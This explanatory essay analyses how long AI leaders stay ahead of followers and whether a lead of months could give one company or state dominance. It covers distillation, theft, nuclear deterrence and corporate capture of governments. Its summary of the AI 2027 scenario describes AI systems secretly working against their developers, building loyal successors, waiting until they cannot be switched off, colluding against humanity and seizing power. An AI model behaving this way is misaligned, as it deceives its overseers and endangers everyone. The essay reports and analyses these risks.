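METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled humans, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software. The best public models now succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. The table converts the measured gaps into doublings, assuming the leader and follower are on the same steady trend.

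| Lag | Where it comes from | Doublings of task length | Leader's multiple | Follower's task length if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.07 | 1.05 | 26 hours |
| 7 weeks | Median stay in first place | 0.4 | 1.4 | 20 hours |
| 4 months | Open-weight models, Epoch AI's test | 1.1 | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | Open-weight models, smooth trend | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7 hours |
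| 11 months | Open-weight models and Mythos Preview | 3.1 | 8.3 | 3 hours |

So the leader's models can handle tasks about twice as long as followers' models can if the lead is four months, and almost four times as long if it is seven. Counting unreleased models could raise that advantage to eightfold, the level used in the earlier example of what dominance might require.

But an eightfold advantage in task length is not the same as an eightfold advantage in power. A model that can do a 27-hour task might be worth far more than one that stops at three hours if nobody can break the task into pieces, but only a little more if people can do so easily. The figures are also rough because they combine a lag on a general index with a doubling time for software tasks.

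AI has affected the economy much less than these ratios suggest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". An extra 0.6% is less than a hundredth of a doubling. Leading developers are already a doubling or more ahead of some of their followers in the length of tasks their models can do, but AI as a whole has hardly changed the size of the economy. If a lead of one doubling in task length were enough for dominance, those developers would probably be dominant already.

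### Learning from what the leader publishes

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of a follower catching up. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to reason on each problem. It didn't publish the details, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users so that competitors couldn't copy it.

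The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek trained an existing model by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematical and programming problems that a computer could check. In an early version of the experiment, the model went from solving about 16% of problems from a difficult mathematics competition at the first attempt to solving 71%. On Epoch AI's current scores, R1 was the first model from a company other than OpenAI to beat o1-preview.

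R1 matched o1 on several benchmarks, but on the index it was three points below the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. Open-weight models didn't pass the full version until July 2025. The gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1 and has since grown.

OpenAI had revealed that the approach worked and roughly what it was. A follower who knows this can skip the dead ends. The method was also new, so the first large gains still took relatively little computing power, and a company with far fewer chips could achieve them. Later gains have needed more, which may be why followers haven't caught up as quickly since.

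DeepSeek published its method and model, so every other developer, including the American leaders, could use them too, as in Kokotajlo's hoarding model.

### Staff and secrets

People who change jobs take knowledge with them, as Samuel Slater did when he took English spinning methods to Rhode Island. In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a new AI laboratory and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some of them with very large offers. Its best model at the time, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133. By early April 2026, almost 19 months had passed since the record exceeded that score. Meta then released Muse Spark, which scored 152.6 and was less than five months behind the record.

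Meta made up about 14 months of its lag with a single release, less than a year after the hiring began. The new staff weren't the only reason, because Meta also had enormous amounts of money and computing power, but it already had those when it was 19 months behind. A rich company can evidently close most of a gap quite quickly if it can hire people who know how the leaders do it.

Theft is harder to study because it is usually secret. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. Files like these can save a follower some of the research, but stealing a finished model could let a follower with enough chips catch up immediately. The follower would fall behind again when the leader trained its next model, unless the stolen model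 helped it keep up.

### Training on the leader's answers

A follower can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. It might send the stronger model millions of questions and train on the answers, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. DeepSeek later said it hadn't done so deliberately, although the web pages in its training data included text written by OpenAI's models.

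The dispute grew in 2026. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

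How much distillation helps is also disputed. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in the answer they gave. The analyst scaling01 looked for when Chinese progress became unusually fast and found that it had outpaced American progress on Artificial Analysis's index since around August to October 2025. This could be a sign of distillation, but the analyst doesn't consider it a good estimate. Chinese developers may also be tuning their models for the tests on that index, or finding it easier to follow than to lead.

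The lag of open-weight models on Epoch AI's index has not shrunk since early 2025. If industrial-scale distillation began after that, it does not seem to have helped Chinese developers catch up with rivals who have more chips, though it may have helped keep them from falling further behind.

Leaders have trouble preventing distillation while they sell access. Anthropic planned a safeguard for Fable 5 that would have secretly made the model worse at helping people develop competing AI. The company dropped the plan after it became controversial, according to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, a newsletter on AI. Soon afterwards, Anthropic withdrew the model from all users while it negotiated with the American government over a separate security problem. This ended sales of access to Fable 5 and must also have stopped distillation from it.

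Not all American companies want strict rules, either. Another issue of the newsletter, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, describes an industry letter supporting open-weight models. The signatories ask policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with the unlawful extraction of models.

### Whether catching up will speed up too

If followers still need four months to match the leader's advances when capability doubles every month, the leader will be 16 times as capable as they are. The lead will be smaller if copying speeds up as well, but there is little evidence on whether it will.

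One reason to expect followers to catch up faster is that they can use the leader's product for their own research. Suppose OpenAI uses one model to build a better one, and uses that to build a third. A follower that can rent the third model can use it to build a fourth, without having paid for the research behind the first two. The follower can go beyond distillation, which trains a model to imitate another's answers, and use the rented model to do new research. Each release therefore helps followers more as the leader's models get better at AI research.

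But the leader doesn't have to release its best model. It could keep that model for its own research and sell a weaker one, or one that is good only at a narrow range of tasks. It could also sell only what the model produces, such as drugs or software. A chip shortage would give it another reason to hold back its best model. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. A developer that can't serve all its customers has to choose between using its chips for them and using them for its own automated researchers. But a shortage also raises the price customers will pay.

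A follower that relies on public models therefore lags the leader by at least the delay before release. For Mythos Preview and Fable 5, that delay was three and a half months, or about one doubling of task length at the current pace. If task length doubled every month and the delay stayed the same, the leader's private model could handle tasks about 11 times as long as any model a follower could rent.

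Kokotajlo doubts that catching up will keep pace, because much of it depends on people. Hiring a researcher takes months regardless of the speed of research, and the researcher's knowledge goes out of date sooner when progress is faster. Knowledge that is six months old is currently less than two doublings behind, but it would be six doublings behind if each doubling took a month.

He also pointed out to Davidson that automation would leave fewer people who know a laboratory's secrets. Suppose 1,000 employees know how a company builds its models and 5% of them leave for rivals each year. Then someone takes the secrets to a competitor about once a week. If AI does the research and only 20 people understand it, this happens about once a year. At ten times today's pace, the leader would make ten years' worth of progress between departures.

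This is a strong argument about staff, but automating research may make theft more attractive. In an automated laboratory, much of the knowledge is inside the models that do the research, so a spy who copied them would get both the secrets and the researchers. A more valuable model also takes no longer to copy. Such a laboratory would leak less often, but a single leak could erase its entire lead.

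AI progress has clearly accelerated only once so far. Models without long reasoning improved by about six points a year on Epoch AI's index, while the frontier has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Open-weight developers took 16 months to pass GPT-4 and seven to nine months to pass the later models in the table, not counting R1, which caught up exceptionally quickly. The lag fell roughly in proportion to the increase in speed, as Kokotajlo's corrected argument implies it should if most progress is shared. But this is close to a single observation, because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out. Since the acceleration, both the pace and the lag have stayed much the same.

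Fable 5.2 scored above the trend, which may mark the start of a second acceleration. If open-weight developers again take seven to nine months to catch up, they will pass its score of 174 between June and August 2027. Passing it earlier would suggest that followers are also catching up faster, while passing it later would suggest that the leaders are extending their lead.

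## Turning a lead in AI into power over rivals

If followers need four months to catch up, the leader has only four months to use its advantage, however many doublings ahead it is. It could defeat its rivals outright or prevent them from catching up, for example by sabotaging their data centres or buying most of the world's new chips. Preventing them from catching up is probably easier, and it gives the leader more time to use its advantage in other ways.

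What a leader can do in three to six months depends on how much of the work is physical. Once inside a network, hackers can copy files or shut it down within hours, but getting into a well-defended one may take years. A country has to design a new weapon, test it, build enough of it and train its forces before using it, and AI may speed up the design much more than the rest. Expanding industry takes even longer. If a fully automated economy doubles in about a year, as Davidson and Binder expect at first, a six-month lead allows only half a doubling. Gaining political influence requires no factories, but people have to come to trust the AI or whoever controls it.

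### The lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for most of these steps. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of other developers. In mid-2026, its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind.

The table shows how this lag changes as AI takes over OpenBrain's research. The speed-up is how many times faster the company improves its algorithms than it would without AI. The last column estimates how long human researchers alone would have needed to make the progress that separates the two companies.

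| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's research speed-up | DeepCent's lag | Ordinary progress in that lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | about 1.5 times | 6 months | about 9 months |
| August 2027 | 25 times | 2 months | almost 3 years |
| November 2027 | about 70 times | 3 months | more than a decade |

In the two months to August 2027, for example, OpenBrain's speed-up rises from 10 to 25, so the company makes almost three years of ordinary progress. The lag in months halves between the first row and the last, but the progress it represents grows more than tenfold. These figures cover only algorithms. The supply of chips grows at its normal pace, so overall AI progress speeds up only about half as much.

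Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. The copying takes less than two hours, but China has spent years infiltrating the company. The United States tries to sabotage DeepCent in return but does no serious damage, because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. DeepCent falls behind again anyway, mostly because it has half OpenBrain's computing power.

That autumn, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their latest AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using it. One of the main arguments against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

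### What the lead achieves in each ending

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes to carry on, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4. In November, with DeepCent three months behind, China offers large concessions in return for a pause. The American president refuses because the United States is winning.

But the United States never turns its lead into a victory. By early 2028, China's AI is also better than people, and both countries spend the year building robots and weapons. In 2029 the two AIs make a deal at humanity's expense. In mid-2030 the AI they designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

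Agent-5 benefits more from the lead than the United States does. Within a few months it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials, who want its help against China. It could plausibly launch a coup as early as December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it chooses a slower, safer route.

After OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027, gaining political influence takes a few months, building a robot industry that makes a million machines a month takes just over a year, and the final takeover takes more than two and a half years. Only gaining political influence fits within a lead of three to six months.

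In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. In November, to protect the shrinking lead, the US government closes the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then has half of the world's AI computing power, five times as much as DeepCent. But switching to a weaker model has used up its lead, and by December DeepCent has equally capable AI.

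By February 2028, OpenBrain is ahead again, and American cyber operations are slowing Chinese research by 40%. China's AI, secretly disloyal, agrees to abandon its government in return for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030, a bloodless coup removes the Communist Party. In this ending, the United States gives up its lead of a few months but wins because it has far more chips.

### What the scenario can show

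Writing a scenario like this is a good way to check whether a story holds together, because the writer has to decide what happens each month and how long each step takes. It can't show how likely the story is, because each step depends on the ones before and a different guess early on could lead to a very different outcome.

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything during 2027. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. A leader three months ahead would finish before its follower had started if the transition took ten weeks, but would be only about a twentieth of the way ahead if it took five years.

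The scenario also has one clear leader, and neither country uses military force to stop the other. It compares forecasting what happens once AI is more capable than the best people to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

They have since revised some of their views. In a note from November 2025, they stressed that 2027 had been the single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A team member has also said that the race between companies was closer than the scenario assumed, but still thought it reasonable to expect one company to lead by a couple of months in a few years.

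The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was for development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

A leader can also use its lead to work on safety. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo put the American lead over China at about six months. He described an option in which the United States slows down by a few months for safety but stays ahead, though he doubts that this would be enough time to make superintelligence safe. The delay would also use up much of the lead, since a country that spends three months of a six-month lead on safety has only three months left in which its rivals have nothing comparable.

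### The case that months could be enough

In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the Gulf War to show what a technological lead is worth. He thought a lead of a couple of years on superintelligence would mean complete dominance, even over a country with nuclear weapons. He also thought it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion was rapid, because those months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far better than people.

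He imagined that a leader in AI might destroy a nuclear arsenal by using better sensors to find submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. With a lead of only months, the leader might instead have to rely on superhuman hacking, smaller swarms of drones that threatened enemy leaders, and biological weapons.

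Most weapons that could destroy an arsenal must be mass-produced. If factories take a year to double their output, a leader is unlikely to build billions of drones in six months. Aschenbrenner's case for the value of a months-long lead therefore depends mainly on hacking and on weapons that work in small numbers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that if China couldn't get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might for a while be the only ones with the most powerful AI. He wasn't sure this would last, but he thought they might be able to turn a temporary lead into a durable one because AI can help build better AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that nuclear deterrence might not hold against a country with very powerful AI.

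Amodei's argument requires only that the leader improve faster than its followers for long enough to build a safer lead, not that anyone win a war in six months. A follower with too few chips may need much longer than six months to make up a six-month lag. Similarly, in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has no lead in December but pulls ahead because it has five times as many chips. The argument also implies that the lead lasts only as long as the followers' shortage of chips.

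### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are probably the best reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be enough against a great power. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, argued this in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025.

Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's. That is almost four doublings, compared with three (an eightfold advantage) in the earlier example of what dominance might require. The United States also has much stronger conventional forces. Yet it can't make Russia give way on anything Russia considers vital, because Russia can threaten to use nuclear weapons.

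This threat works as long as a country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of the country's nuclear weapons at once, cut its leaders off from the forces that launch them, or intercept the missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar hardly works underwater, and engineers design them to be quieter than the sea around them. AI might find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. But one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine could still lose its largest cities.

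Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore think that an attacker would need to be almost certain of success, and that even a 95% effective first strike would remain an enormous gamble. For example, if a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 60% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

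The attacker also can't rehearse the strike on the real target. Even if an AI system appeared to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon, a president would have to decide whether to trust the result before launching hundreds or thousands of warheads. More intelligence could improve the estimate without proving it right. This objection is very strong because a single mistake could kill millions of people.

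Cyberattacks may be a more promising way to prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, but their occupants still need networks to send orders. But here too, an attacker couldn't fully test its software on the actual target, and it would have to block every route an order could take.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a fast takeoff could open "windows of vulnerability", in which AI improves faster than threatened countries can protect their weapons. Some protection is cheap and doesn't require equally good AI. A country can build decoys, cover roads with netting, make its mobile launchers drive faster or play recordings of submarines under water. But governments may not do even these things in time if doublings take only a few weeks.

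Rivals may also fail to notice the danger. They can see a leader covering the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, and can respond, but they may see nothing if it uses better AI to analyse satellite images and signals it already collects. The advances a leader could use within a few months are therefore often the ones that give the least warning. Armed forces would still need time to test a new capability and plan around it.

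Deterrence has limits too. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the others depend on allies or have no nuclear protection. Deterrence makes a short lead much less useful against a nuclear power, but a leader that stayed ahead for several years might have time to build the sensors and defences that it couldn't build in six months.

### Rivals who act first

A leader might never get to use its lead if frightened rivals act before it is ready. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state that saw a rival approaching AI dominance could sabotage the rival's projects, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, going as far as attacking data centres. The threat of sabotage would give each state a reason not to try for dominance, a situation they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured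 destruction.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that rivals might threaten war, or refuse to supply parts needed for making chips, unless the leading country shared its model. This would be harder against a group of allied countries that controlled the whole chip supply chain.

If rivals are willing to do these things, a leader has to protect itself well before its AI becomes decisive, which makes a lead less valuable than the arithmetic suggests. But continuous progress makes it hard for rivals to know when to act. If a leader's AI doubles in capability every month, then three months before it becomes dangerous, its capability is only an eighth of the dangerous level. Rivals might think it absurd to start a war at that point, but a month or two later it might be too late.

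Sabotage might also fail. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks come too late to do much harm because China has already isolated its main data centre. Missiles could still destroy the building, but attacking a nuclear power's territory would be very dangerous, so the leader might not believe a rival's threat to do so. A rival also can't respond to progress it hasn't noticed. A threat of sabotage is therefore most credible when takeoff is slow and AI research depends on a few large, visible sites.

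*AI 2040* proposes building a version of this threat into an agreement. Chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown, so if the agreement broke down, the race would restart with far more computing power than before. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. With research ten times as fast, a step from automated AI research to superintelligence that would have taken a year would take about five weeks. A two-month lead might then be enough to finish before anyone else had begun.

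Under their plan, if the agreement collapsed, the countries would therefore destroy the data centres they had built since making it. This would return computing power to roughly its earlier level and lengthen the takeoff again. The threat works only if each country believes that the others can and will carry it out.

### Companies that gain control of states

Nuclear weapons protect a state from foreign enemies, but they do little to protect its government from a company at home. Christiano had accepted that a great power could eventually defeat its rivals easily, but not that a company could. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo suggested that they had been talking past each other. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, with the help of advanced technology and maybe some dirty tricks, rather than fighting a war against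 the United States. He usually assumed that the company's AI had already taken over the company.

If he is right, it matters much less that a billion-dollar project is nearly 17 doublings short of the world economy. The project might only need to win over or replace a few thousand people to influence a government.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would also be extremely effective in internal power struggles. He said a president could hardly become a dictator by threatening to bomb American cities. An AI, however, could plan campaigns, advise officials and manage negotiations. A company could also train its AI to secretly serve the company's leaders, then sell it to the government and the armed forces. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo gave the more modest example of a chatbot with 100 million American users that subtly promotes its owners' political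 views.

Forethought thinks that a private company is less likely to become a world government than a project run by one or more states. A government has far more force than a company. It can monitor the company and, if the company becomes too powerful, take it over or threaten to. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the American government would probably take over the AI companies whether or not it reached an agreement with China, because it already has legal powers it could use and many voters dislike the companies.

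Officials could occupy a data centre in a day, but a company would probably need months to gain enough influence to prevent this, which is a serious problem if its ambitions are obvious. Its chances are much better if officials underestimate its AI, or come to depend on it before they realise how powerful it is. Secrecy makes both more likely. In *AI 2027*, only a small group knows what OpenBrain's best systems can do for much of 2027.

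Once a company controls a government, its position no longer depends on having the best AI. Its rivals might match its models six months later, but they would face a state with an army, courts and the power to tax them or shut them down. Political influence is therefore a particularly dangerous use of a short lead, because its effects can last long after the lead is gone.

Government intervention could stop the company without preventing domination by one actor. If officials seize the leading project, its lead passes to a state that already has an army and much more money. Forethought also warns that a government forced to act in a hurry would probably leave other countries out. Those countries might see the result as more threatening than the company was.

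### Published probabilities

Few people have put a number on the chance that one actor will gain a decisive advantage. In 2019, Kokotajlo estimated it at 30% or more, assuming a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. His later correction removed much of the support for that estimate.

Forethought gives conditions instead of a number. It says the first project is more likely to dominate if AI improves very quickly, if the rapid improvement lasts a long time, and if the project can keep improving its AI without relying on outsiders. It thinks current evidence can't rule out an intelligence explosion that is extreme in all of these ways.

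*AI 2040* gives a probability for its own plan, but not for domination by one actor. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it puts the chance of that plan or something like it happening at 5–20%. That leaves at least 80% for all other futures, which include close races and other kinds of agreement as well as domination by one actor.
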